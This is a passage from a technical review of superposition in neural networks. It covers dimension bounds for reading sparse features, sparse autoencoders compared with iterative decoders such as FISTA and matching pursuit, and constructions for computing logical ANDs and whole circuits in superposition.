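If x is noisy, part of the tolerance ε must cover the noise. Reserving half of ε for this quadruples the required number of dimensions. The noise on each neuron must also be small. For a fixed failure probability, the maximum allowed size shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln m) as m grows.

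Vompa's proof also helps to explain why uniform guarantees need another factor of k. For one set of active features, the proof adds up the failure probabilities of m readings, which produces the term ln m. Covering every input with binary features also requires adding up the failure probabilities for every possible set of k features. The logarithm of the number of such sets is roughly k ln(m/k), so the bound grows from order k log m to order k² log(m/k). In the example, about 32,000 dimensions are therefore enough for a uniform guarantee, less than half of the 73,700 obtained by bounding every pair of directions separately.

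### The numbers side by side

The table compares the example with a larger case. In every row, active features have strength 1 and there is no external noise. The thresholding rows use either the best threshold or a tolerance of 1/2. "Typical inputs" are those whose active features are chosen independently of the randomly drawn directions.

| Decoder and formula | Guarantee | m = 100,000, k = 20 | m = 1,000,000, k = 100 |
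|---|---|---|---|
| L1 decoding, k ln(m/k) | every input, unknown constant set to 1 | 170 | 920 |
| Thresholded readout, (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | every input, lower bound, unknown constant set to 1 | 1,140 | 20,000 |
| Thresholded readout, explicit lower bound | every input | 359 | 9,614 |
| Thresholded readout, enough with random directions | every input | 32,000 | 826,000 |
| Thresholded readout, 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)² | typical inputs, limit for large m and k | 1,050 | 6,870 |
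| LASSO, 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1 | typical inputs, limit for large m and k | 482 | 2,860 |
| Matching pursuit, 2k ln(m − k) | typical inputs, limit for large m and k | 461 | 2,760 |
| Linear readout, bound by Vompa | one fixed active set, 1% failure | 2,690 | 15,300 |

The two rows with unknown constants show how the requirements grow, but they cannot be used to predict the size of a layer. The preprint by Fletcher and colleagues cites a result that L1 decoding of a typical noiseless input needs about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions with random directions, twice the number in the first row. A uniform guarantee with random directions needs at least as many.

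In the smaller case, the explicit lower bound is too weak to show that a readout needs more dimensions to work on every input than to work on typical inputs. In the larger case, a readout needs at least 9,614 dimensions to work on every input, but about 6,870 are enough for typical inputs. The minimum that works on every input could be anywhere between 9,614 and 826,000.

### Which guarantee suits a trained network

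A uniform guarantee covers far more inputs than a network will ever receive. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 active features out of 100,000, and hardly any of them would occur in text. Training minimizes average error, which is not reduced by correctly reading combinations that never appear. A uniform guarantee is appropriate when the goal is to rule out failures even on inputs designed to cause them.

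*The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that the guarantees for typical inputs average over active features drawn independently of the dictionary, and that this kind of reliability does not imply robustness. In a trained network, correlations between features can break this independence assumption and, as discussed earlier, make interference either smaller or larger.

A guarantee for a specified list of inputs lies between these two cases. If N sets of active binary features must all be decoded correctly, ln(2mN/δ) replaces ln(2m/δ) in the earlier calculation. For a trillion sets in the smaller example, with a 1% chance that any of them fails, about 7,100 dimensions are enough. This is 2.6 times the requirement for a single set and less than a quarter of the requirement for all sets. This kind of guarantee seems more realistic for a network with a large but limited range of inputs, although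 it still assumes random directions and equal strengths. Vompa found that the strengths of active features in one language model fell off steeply, which would make the dimension counts for thresholding too low.

These results also concern probes that someone could choose, whereas a network's next layer uses the weights that training produced. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which predicts errors on combinations of concepts from the geometry of features, therefore treats the network's own linear decoding as an imperfect version of the ideal probes. If a probe differs from the ideal one by a vector of length 0.05, and x has a length of about √20, the reading can change by as much as 0.22, which is almost half of a tolerance of 1/2. A layer can also have enough dimensions for an accurate probe even if the network doesn't use the feature. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialized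 networks make many properties linearly readable.

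## Single-pass and iterative decoders on the same activations

Researchers do not know a trained network's feature directions in advance, so they often look for them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. The encoder of a basic SAE is a one-step readout, ẑ = ReLU(Wx + b), with one output per candidate feature. The decoder rebuilds the activations from a weighted sum of learned directions, x̂ = Dẑ + c, where D is the learned dictionary, an estimate of A, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active outputs.

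If D is fixed and the penalty is the L1 norm, finding the best ẑ for a given x is the LASSO problem. An iterative decoder solves this problem separately for each x, whereas the encoder learns one set of weights and uses it for every input. Statisticians call the encoder's approach amortized inference because most of the computation happens during training. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using the encoder instead of finding the best sparse code for the same activations.

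A small gap between the encoder and the optimizer does not guarantee that the features are correct. If the directions in D are wrong, the encoder's output can exactly match that of an optimizer that uses D, and neither will recover the features the network represents.

### Why a single pass cannot be exact

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse feature vector, even where compressed sensing can. They assume that the number of features m exceeds the activation dimension d, that at least two features can be active at once, and that any k-sparse vector of real values can occur. They count the encoder as successful only if it returns the exact value of every feature, apart from its sign.

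Their proof uses the matrix M = WA, whose entry M_ij is the reading of feature i when only feature j is active with value 1. In a slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. Activate feature j alone. Its output must be 1 and all others must be 0, so M_jj = 1 and every other M_ij is zero or negative.
2. Activate features i and j together. The reading of feature i is now 1 + M_ij, and it must still equal 1, so M_ij = 0.
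3. This holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix and has rank m. But M has rank at most d, because the activations have only d dimensions.

With k = 1, only the first step applies, so the theorem does not rule out exact decoding. For example, with three directions at 120 degrees, the ReLU readout is exact when one feature is active but halves the values when two are active.

O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem also covers encoders with a bias. Replacing the ReLU with another function of each reading does not help either, because if M_ij is not zero, different values of feature i can produce the same reading when feature j offsets the difference, and no function of that reading can distinguish those values. The theorem limits how well an encoder can recover feature values more than how well it can detect which features are active, since a threshold can still identify up to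 two active binary features among those three directions.

The theorem does not specify how large the error is or how often it occurs. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the theorem is therefore compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders usually find the active features. Those proofs assume randomly drawn feature values and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary, and allow a small probability of failure. The theorem also does not cover encoders with several layers, such as LISTA.

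### Tests with known features

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They paired each learned feature with a true one and averaged the absolute correlations between their values. A score of 1 means the method recovered every feature up to order and scale.

The experiments compare the SAE with an MLP encoder, which has a hidden layer before its output, and with two methods that optimize the feature values for each input. One method uses a trained SAE's dictionary, or the true dictionary if it is known, and the other, sparse coding, learns its own dictionary.

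| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| True feature values | An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| True dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimizing each input scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods, which were close together |

The second row is the clearest evidence for the gap, because every method used the same, correct dictionary. However, eight dimensions were few even for the optimizer, since L1 decoding of typical inputs requires approximately 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which is ten here. About half the feature values were also negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the proof, they could not output those values, which would lower their scores for a reason unrelated to interference.

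A larger test used 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The same formula gives about 156 as the number of dimensions needed, so recovery should be possible. The MLP's advantage over the SAE was slightly larger in this test. When neither the values nor the dictionary were known, sparse coding beat the SAE at nearly every problem size, and its lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts success. Its lead was smaller when some features were much more common than others.

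### The encoder or the dictionary

When an SAE does badly, the cause could be its encoder or its dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate the two. They drew active feature values between 0 and 1 and mixed them with a random dictionary. As a benchmark, they ran FISTA, the faster version of ISTA, on each input with the true dictionary.

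With m = 50 to 200 features and k = 3 to 10 of them active, the benchmark's correlation score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions d passed about 2k ln(m/k). The scores of SAEs trained on the same kind of activations also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

More training data did not remove the difference. One test had 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions. DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, scored about 0.5 with 100 training inputs and 0.98 with 1,000. Even with 100,000 inputs, a ReLU SAE and a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the largest readings, stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45. A JumpReLU SAE, which sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, fell below 0.1.

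The limits of a single pass cannot fully explain these scores. If features vary independently and equally, the best linear readout explains a fraction d/m of their variance on average. In this test d/m is about 0.47, which gives a correlation of about √0.47, or 0.69, and a readout with a ReLU can do at least as well. Roughly half of the gap between the SAEs and DL-FISTA must therefore come from the learned weights.

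Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. In tests with ten active features and 5,000 training inputs, the score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, similar to the score with the original encoder. DL-FISTA scored between 0.75 and 0.95 where it could learn a good dictionary. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output gave the same result as starting from zero. This is expected because every local minimum of the LASSO is also a global minimum.

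Replacing the SAE encoder with FISTA helped more when the LASSO penalty was better chosen. With 5,000 features, FISTA raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the true dictionary gave about 0.95. The better decoder thus closed about a fifth of the gap, and closing the rest required a better dictionary. This division is not strict, because a one-pass encoder would also lose some accuracy with the true dictionary, as O'Neill and colleagues' second comparison shows.

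The Top-K SAE was an exception with 100 features. Its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using its dictionary. The Top-K encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in the test of training data, which used the same numbers of features. The FISTA and encoder scores come from different test inputs, but they suggest that the encoder was the main problem in this case.

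The methods that had to learn the dictionary did poorly when it was large. With 5,000 features and ten active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 outputs, only about one of which matched an active feature. The Top-K SAE activated about ten, nearly all of them wrong. The learned directions had roughly the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. DL-FISTA also failed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25, and its correlation score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. FISTA with the true dictionary remained accurate, although the paper gives its lowest score as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. When thousands of features are unknown, a better decoder therefore helps little until there is a better way to learn the dictionary.

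The training objective also affects what an SAE learns. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that standard SAEs treat neighbouring patches of an image as independent. They added a loss term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features, and used an encoder that draws on a patch's neighbours. These changes improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Their method still uses a learned encoder, so better assumptions can improve recovery without a separate optimization for each input.

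### Unseen combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their tests around another weakness of fixed decoders. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list during training and from the second half in the test inputs. A probe trained to detect feature 1 can succeed in training by relying partly on the features that are usually active with it, but it then fails when different features are active instead.

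The task was to tell whether feature 1 had a value above 0.5. In the setting with 100 features and 47 dimensions, a classifier using DL-FISTA's feature values was right on 88% of the new combinations, compared with 68% for a linear probe on the activations. The SAEs did worse than the probe.

Iterative decoding does better in these results partly because of the chosen dimension. For ten equally strong features out of 100, the condition for thresholding to work on typical inputs would require about 265 dimensions, more than one per feature. The test therefore compares the decoders at a dimension where L1 decoding has just become possible and one-step detection is still unreliable. Its results don't show how the decoders would compare in a network with more dimensions per active feature.

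### Autoencoders that subtract what they have found

An SAE can also be trained with iterative decoding built in, so the dictionary adapts to it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built one from matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE selects features one at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but sets each value only once, to the feature's inner product with the residual. To be selected, a feature that overlaps with an earlier one has to account for part of the activation that the earlier one did not.

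MP-SAE was compared with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 directions, MP-SAE reconstructed the images more accurately than the others at every number of active features, although it had half as many parameters. With ten active features, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

The learned dictionary's directions also overlapped more than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the ones selected for any single image overlapped less. The first selections tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-pass encoders push training towards nearly perpendicular directions because they cannot separate strongly overlapping ones. These images have no known true features, so the test measures reconstruction and structure but not recovery of true features.

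A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), used synthetic features arranged in a tree, with overlap within each level but none between levels. MP-SAE was the only method tested that preserved both patterns. The paper describes the features found after the first step as nonlinearly accessible. Each step applies a linear projection to the residual, but the residual depends on earlier selections, so it is a nonlinear function of x.

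Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that never correcting earlier values leads to errors. Suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.6 and their features have values 1 and 0.5. The first step assigns 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 to feature 1, and the second assigns only 0.32 to feature 2. FISTA adjusts both values together and approaches 1 and 0.5 when the penalty is small. Orthogonal matching pursuit also avoids the error, by refitting.

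### Results on language models

Some methods for language models replace only the encoder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE and finds the feature values with gradient pursuit, an approximation of orthogonal matching pursuit that runs efficiently on neural network hardware. This lets the analyst change the number of active features without retraining. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies matching pursuit to a dictionary of stored activations, so there is no encoder to train.

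O'Neill and colleagues compared three complete methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of text. Each method learned 16,896 directions for the 768-dimensional activations. To measure the features' interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain 500 features per method from text examples that activated them. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

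| Method | Normalized reconstruction error | Average number of active features | Median prediction score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The MLP result is evidence that a stronger encoder can still produce features people understand. But the iterative method, which uses the most computation per input, did no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning and say that the MLP's advantage still needs an explanation. The count of 19 active features in the last row depends on ignoring values below 0.00001, because the iterative method left almost no values at exactly zero.

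Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on feature values from two language models, using eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, the average accuracy was 92.38% with DL-FISTA and 92.21% with both the SAE and the original activations. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA reached 95.79%, the Top-K SAE 94.63% and the original activations 95.62%. DL-FISTA was better than the SAE on all eight datasets and the original activations on six.

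The advantage over the SAE on Gemma-2-2B is consistent, but the advantage over the unprocessed activations is tiny. A classifier can also reach high accuracy by combining many incorrect features. In the synthetic tests, linear probes could predict a single label well even when they recovered the full set of features very poorly. The Pythia autoencoder was trained on only 50,000 tokens, a small fraction of what O'Neill and colleagues used, so its result may be weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

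### Which decoder an analyst should use

The decoder that recovers more features is not necessarily the right one for interpreting a network. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for one-pass encoders to a 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, who worried that a more powerful method might find features the transformer does not use. A layer with just one linear map and a nonlinearity may be unable to use a feature that only an optimizer can recover.

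O'Neill and colleagues consider it too strict to limit the decoder to a single pass, because the activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Klindt and colleagues also call for efficient inference algorithms that close the amortization gap. But a single inner product may still be enough to read a feature that took many layers to compute, such as whether a text is in French.

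A better argument for the stronger decoder is that the analyst and the next layer have different tasks. An analyst who wants to know what can be learned about an input from its activations can use any decoder that works reliably on new inputs, even one that takes hundreds of steps. Restricting the decoder would only hide information that the activations contain.

Usable information makes this distinction precise. It measures how much seeing the activations improves a given class of decoders' predictions of a feature. For example, when the two rare features share one dimension as x = z_1 − z_2, x carries far more usable information about each feature for a ReLU readout than for a linear decoder.

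A network can increase the usable information about a feature as it processes its activations, but not the total information. If the next layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), a linear decoder can read both features almost perfectly. Similarly, a feature that only an optimizer can recover at layer 9 might become readable in one step at layer 12. The next layer could not use the feature, but the network as a whole still could. Analysts can look for this by training one-step readouts on later layers, although an improvement could also mean that the network recomputed the feature from other parts of the text.

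A one-pass SAE is not a faithful model of the next layer either. The SAE for GPT-2 Small has 16,896 encoder units, whereas each MLP block in that model has 3,072 hidden neurons. A single neuron could read any one of the SAE's features, but the block has too few neurons for each feature to have its own. The SAE's success therefore shows that the features can be read individually, but doesn't show that the next block reads them all.

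An optimizer's corrections can mislead an analyst who wants to explain what the next layer does. With three feature directions 120 degrees apart and true values of 1, 0.2 and 0, the ReLU readout misses feature 2, but non-negative L1 decoding recovers it. If the next layer uses the ReLU readout, however, it behaves as though feature 2 were absent, so an explanation based on the corrected value would be wrong.

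Both kinds of decoder can show that the activations contain a feature, but not that the network uses it. A more direct test of use is to change the feature's contribution to x and see whether the network's output changes. Superposition complicates this test too. In the example, removing feature 2 raises the readings of features 1 and 3 by 0.1 each, so the output of a layer that never reads feature 2 could still change. A change is evidence that the layer uses feature 2 only if it differs from what those shifts alone would cause.

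## How a layer computes on superposed features

Besides storing features, a layer may have to compute new ones from them, such as the AND of two features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, say that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. The ReLU reconstruction models of 2022 do not meet this definition, because they have one output neuron per feature. (*Compressed Computation* (2025) uses a separate term, compressed computation, for the problem of having too few neurons and parameters for the task.)

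The simplest computation only rearranges features. Suppose the next layer needs feature 1 in the direction that feature 2 now has, feature 2 in the direction of feature 3, and so on. One could read all m features with the probes in B, reorder the readings with a matrix P, and write them back with A. All three steps are linear, so a single matrix does the whole job:

x → APBᵀx.

This matrix is d × d, and the m readings appear only in its derivation. The running layer never holds more than d numbers, so it rearranges the features without recovering the feature vector. Interference remains a problem because each neuron sums the errors of all the readings that the matrix writes to it. The constructions below for superposed inputs also merge reading and writing into one matrix, and they apply their nonlinearity to the d neurons instead of the m features.

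### Computing every AND of two features

Hänni and colleagues study the universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of m binary features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. If few features are active at once, Hänni and colleagues need far fewer. Their construction starts with inputs that are not in superposition, so each feature has its own input coordinate:

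1. Connect each feature to each neuron with probability p. A connection has weight 1, and all other weights are 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. Its output is then the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if the subset has no active features.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all neurons that have connections from both.

In a layer with 10,000 neurons, 1,000 features and p = 0.05, each neuron receives about 50 features, and each feature reaches about 500 neurons. A neuron receives both features of a given pair with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so each of the 499,500 pairs has about 25 neurons that receive both. The table shows the average reading for the AND of features 1 and 2.

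| Active features | Correct value | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and one other | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 and one other | 0 | 0.05 |
| two others | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 and nine others | 0 | 0.45 |

In the third row, feature 1 alone cancels the bias, bringing the 25 neurons exactly to zero. The other active feature raises a neuron's output to 1 if it is in that neuron's subset, which is true for about 5% of the 25. In the fourth row, a neuron gives a false output only if both outside features are in its subset. All the errors are positive, so a reading is never below the correct value.

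The false reading grows by p with each additional outside feature, so its size is at most about pk. To make it smaller, one can lower p, but then fewer neurons serve each pair. If c is the number of neurons per pair, p = √(c/d), and an error of ε requires

d = ck²/ε².

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons. The number of features matters indirectly, because c varies from pair to pair. In the example, the pairs with the smallest c, out of 499,500, have only five or six neurons, and three or four accidental connections would raise a false reading above 1/2. With more pairs, the average c has to be larger to keep the smallest c high enough, but it only has to grow with a power of log m.

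Hänni and colleagues set p to log² m/√d and show that, for fixed k, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough. This width grows very slowly when m is large, but for 1,000 features the formula gives more than five million neurons even with ε = 1, about ten times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows with m and doesn't give a practical way to build a layer for 1,000 features.

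The same layer design can compute the AND of n features if the bias is changed to −(n − 1) and the connection probability is raised to about log² m/d^(1/n), so that enough neurons connect to all n features. Other logical operations can be built by adding and subtracting features and their ANDs. The OR of two features is z_1 + z_2 minus their AND, and the XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is active, is z_1 + z_2 minus twice their AND. A single layer can therefore make the result of any small logic circuit readable, although the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the circuit.

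### Inputs that are already in superposition

When the features arrive as x = Az, a neuron has no input coordinate that belongs to a single feature. It can use the feature's reading along a_i instead. Adding up the readings of all features in a subset S and subtracting 1 gives the neuron

ReLU(⟨Σ_{i∈S} a_i, x⟩ − 1).

Each neuron's weight vector is the sum of the feature directions in its subset. As in the rearranging example, the matrix that reads the features and the matrix that distributes them to neurons combine into one, so the layer computes superposed ANDs directly from superposed inputs.

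Each neuron also collects the interference of all the features in its subset. A subset contains about pm features, and each reading has noise of about √(k/d), so the total noise is about √(pmk/d). Suppose 20,000 features share 10,000 dimensions, with p = 0.05 and k = 2 as before. Each subset has 1,000 features, and the noise is 0.45. When one member of a pair and one outside feature are active, the neurons of that pair are near zero, where the ReLU keeps positive noise and removes negative noise, so the average false reading rises from 0.05 to about 0.22. That is still well below 1, and the layer handles almost 200 million pairs.

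Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a sufficient width of order √m/ε² for superposed inputs, ignoring logarithms, while their abstract gives m^(2/3). The noise estimate supports the larger figure. Each neuron's noise stays small only if pmk is well below d, and p must be at least √(c/d) for each pair to have c neurons. Together, these conditions require d^(3/2) to be well above mk√c, so for fixed k the width grows as m^(2/3).

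### Random weights

A layer with random weights can make ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and leave out the bias. The probe that reads the AND of features i and j has coefficient +η on each neuron whose weights from i and j have the same sign, and −η on each neuron where the signs differ.

When both features are active, their contributions reinforce each other in neurons where the signs agree and partly cancel where they differ. The ReLU keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero, so neurons with matching signs have a higher average output than the others. The probe measures this difference, and η scales it to 1. If feature i is inactive, its weights don't affect the outputs, so the difference is zero apart from noise.

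With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, two of them active, the noise on such a reading is about 0.04. The largest error among all 499,500 readings would usually be around 0.2, so a threshold of 1/2 would classify every pair correctly. The random layer is more reliable here than the subset construction because each probe averages over all 10,000 neurons instead of about 25. The errors in both grow in proportion to k. With 20 active features, the random layer has noise of about 0.5, and the subset layer's average false reading for a pair with one active member is 0.95, so neither would be usable at this width.

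Random weights also work on superposed inputs, for any number of features up to a fixed power of d. The activation vectors must have nearly the same length, because the size of the signal depends on the strength of the rest of the input. If the lengths vary, Hänni and colleagues use two extra layers to add a suitable multiple of a random vector. This evens out the lengths and barely changes any feature's reading.

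A probe can read the AND of any two features from a random layer, even though the layer was not trained to compute it. This is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a network uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, as Marks observed in 2024, probes can find XORs of arbitrary concepts in language models. They give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, because some of the features these find could be by-products that no later layer uses.

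The probe in such a test reads one AND at a time. When the next layer uses many ANDs, accurate computation is harder because each of its neurons adds up the errors of many readings.

### Removing errors between layers

Errors can grow quickly over several layers, because a neuron that computes an AND can double the error of its two readings. If the error doubles in every layer, an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1/2 after nine layers.

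Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that do nothing but correct errors. A correction layer moves all m features to a new set of directions and rounds the result:

1. Assign each feature to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron.
2. Read every feature from the old activations and add its reading, with the assigned sign, to each of its neurons. As before, one d × d matrix does both.
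3. Round the value on each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

If the readings were perfect, each neuron's value before rounding would be the sum of the signs of the active features assigned to it, which is a whole number. Rounding therefore restores the correct value as long as the accumulated error is below 1/3. The rounding function is a staircase with flat steps around the whole numbers and steep slopes between them, which a sum of eight ReLUs can produce. Rounding fails if three or more active features with the same sign are assigned to the same neuron, but this is rare when k is small.

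Suppose two million features share d = 1,000,000 dimensions and k = 4 features are active. Each feature feeds about 500 neurons, and each neuron receives about 1,000 features. If every reading has an error of 0.003 with a random sign, the errors on a neuron add up to about 0.095, so only about one neuron in 2,000 is off by more than 1/3. After rounding, the activations are almost exactly a sum of four new directions. Reading a feature from them has an error of about √(k/d), or 0.002, which comes from the overlap of the new directions and not from the errors in the original readings.

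The same calculation shows how many features the method can support. Each neuron collects m/√(dk) readings. If their errors are about √(k/d), the sum has a standard deviation of

√(m√k / d^(3/2)).

For fixed k, this stays small only if m is well below d^(3/2), which is why Hänni and colleagues obtain circuits of width about d^(3/2) in a network of width d. For one million dimensions, d^(3/2) is one billion, but keeping the standard deviation at 0.1 with four active features requires m to be at most five million, which is 200 times smaller.

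In such a deep network, an AND layer computes only about m chosen ANDs, not one for every possible pair, because the results must fit into the same number of dimensions for the next step. For a logic circuit with m values per step and L steps, Hänni and colleagues use a network with 2L layers and a width of order m^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithms. The network works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse at every step.

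If a trained network corrected errors like this, changing its activations should have little effect until the change is large enough, and then a sudden effect. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel that found plateaus in GPT-2 Small, where small changes to the activations hardly affected the output. They call this weak evidence for error correction. A network could ignore small changes for other reasons.

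### Output channels and exact values

The subset construction connects features to neurons without regard to which ANDs the network must compute. Adler and Shavit instead start from a list of m′ required ANDs and give each one its own small set of neurons, which they call an output channel. They assume at first that at most two input features are active.

Each feature in the input has a code, a random set of about log m neurons that are set to 1 when the feature is active. The average over a feature's code is its reading. An AND layer then works as follows:

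1. Choose a random set of about log m′ neurons as the channel of each required AND.
2. Send the readings of both features in the AND to every neuron in its channel.
3. Subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so that a neuron in the channel outputs 1 only if both features are active.
4. Average over each channel, and write the result to a new random code for the next layer.
5. Apply a threshold to every neuron, so that the values become exactly 0 or 1.

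Steps 1 and 2 determine a single d × d matrix that maps the input codes to the channels, and a second matrix carries out step 4. The threshold in step 5 takes two ReLU operations. For a neuron with value v, the layer computes y = ReLU(v − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is exactly 0 if v is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if v is at least 3/4. Applying this threshold to the features themselves would require a separate neuron for each feature.

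If features 1 and 2 share a channel of 18 neurons, activating only feature 1 gives each of these neurons a sum of 1, which the bias cancels. A false output requires a second active feature whose own channels include some of the same neurons. This is unlikely if each feature takes part in only one AND, but a feature in many ANDs has many channels. Adler and Shavit therefore call a feature light if it takes part in at most m′^(1/4) ANDs, and heavy otherwise.

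Suppose there are 100 million ANDs. Then m′^(1/4) is 100, log m′ is about 18, and √m′ log m′ is about 184,000. In a layer of that width, a light feature with 100 partners occupies about 1,840 neurons. Two such features share about 18 neurons by chance, as many as a channel contains, but these are scattered over many channels and contribute little to any one average. If each feature had ten times as many partners, the chance overlap would be about 100 times as large.

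For ANDs of two heavy features, Adler and Shavit switch to input channels. Each feature has one random set of neurons for all its ANDs, and the neurons that two features share serve as the channel for their AND, as in the universal AND construction. This is feasible because there cannot be many heavy features. Each takes part in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, and each AND has only two inputs, so there are fewer than 2m′^(3/4) heavy features. ANDs that combine a light and a heavy feature need a further split and an extra gate that detects when two heavy features are active.

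Adler and Shavit prove that on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons are enough for all three cases, which is within a factor of √log m′ of their lower bound. In the example, the formula gives about 184,000 neurons, far fewer than the 100 million needed with one neuron per AND, although the formula omits constant factors that could make the actual number several times larger. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later reported output channels in small trained networks.

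### Why the two methods differ

Both methods round neuron values, which should be whole numbers, and this rounding can remove almost all the accumulated error at once. The methods differ mainly in how many neurons represent each feature.

Hänni and colleagues' correction layer spreads each feature over about √(d/k) neurons. If a feature shares one neuron with an active feature, its reading changes by only √(k/d), so every feature can be read with high accuracy. But each neuron collects a great many features, and their errors limit m to about d^(3/2).

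Adler and Shavit give each feature a code of only about log m neurons. If an inactive feature shares one of these neurons with an active feature, its reading changes by 1/log m, or about 0.07 for two million features. That is a large error for a precise reading, but the next threshold tolerates an error of up to 1/4 on each neuron, and each neuron is in the codes of only about (m log m)/d features. When the layer only rearranges the features, the expected error on a neuron is of order (m log² m)/d² for a fixed number of active features. The number of features can therefore grow almost as fast as d².

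This efficiency depends strongly on sparsity. When k features are active instead of two, Adler and Shavit's extension multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k·2^k·log m. With ten active features, k·2^k alone is 10,240. The width that Hänni and colleagues need for deep circuits grows only as k².

The guarantees also differ. Adler and Shavit test a randomly constructed layer on every pair of active inputs and start again if it makes a mistake. The finished layer makes no errors on any allowed input, so one can chain any number of such layers. Hänni and colleagues allow a negligible fraction of inputs to fail. Neither guarantee covers features with continuous values, which would lose information if rounded to whole numbers.

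### From logic gates to small networks

Bushnaq and Mendel extended these ideas from logic gates to whole networks in the 2024 post *Circuits in Superposition*. They compress T small networks, or circuits, into one large network that runs any k of them at a time. Each circuit can carry out an arbitrary task, and its activations don't need to be binary or consist of separate feature directions.

The method again relies on redundancy and averaging. Each circuit gets a random subspace of the large network's activations. Several neurons in the large network replace each circuit neuron, and their outputs are averaged. If another active circuit uses one of these neurons, that neuron gives a wrong value, but the average changes only a little. Bushnaq and Mendel estimated that the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits combined, ignoring logarithmic factors. The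 number of parameters therefore limits the number of circuits, rather than the number of neurons.

The estimate was right for one layer, but the error calculation for several layers was wrong. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025). They point out that an inactive circuit's activations can be zero, but its weights are always present in the large network's matrices. A small error in those activations therefore passes through the weights and reaches the active circuits in the next layer. If each circuit has w neurons per layer, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer. This factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, which is the case of interest.

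The correction makes two changes. Each circuit must be robust when it is inactive, meaning that a small error in its input still leads to an output of exactly zero. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay at zero, and the errors cannot pass through them. The assignment of neurons also becomes more regular. Each circuit neuron still has several copies, but two neurons from different circuits never share more than one large neuron, and a new assignment in every layer prevents the same circuits from interfering repeatedly. With these changes, Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the number of circuits can reach about

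T = d²/(k²w²),

ignoring logarithms. By contrast, the number of circuits whose activations a layer can merely store grows exponentially with d. They also note that the returning error first appears in the second layer, so an experiment with a single computing layer cannot show whether a network has learned to control it.

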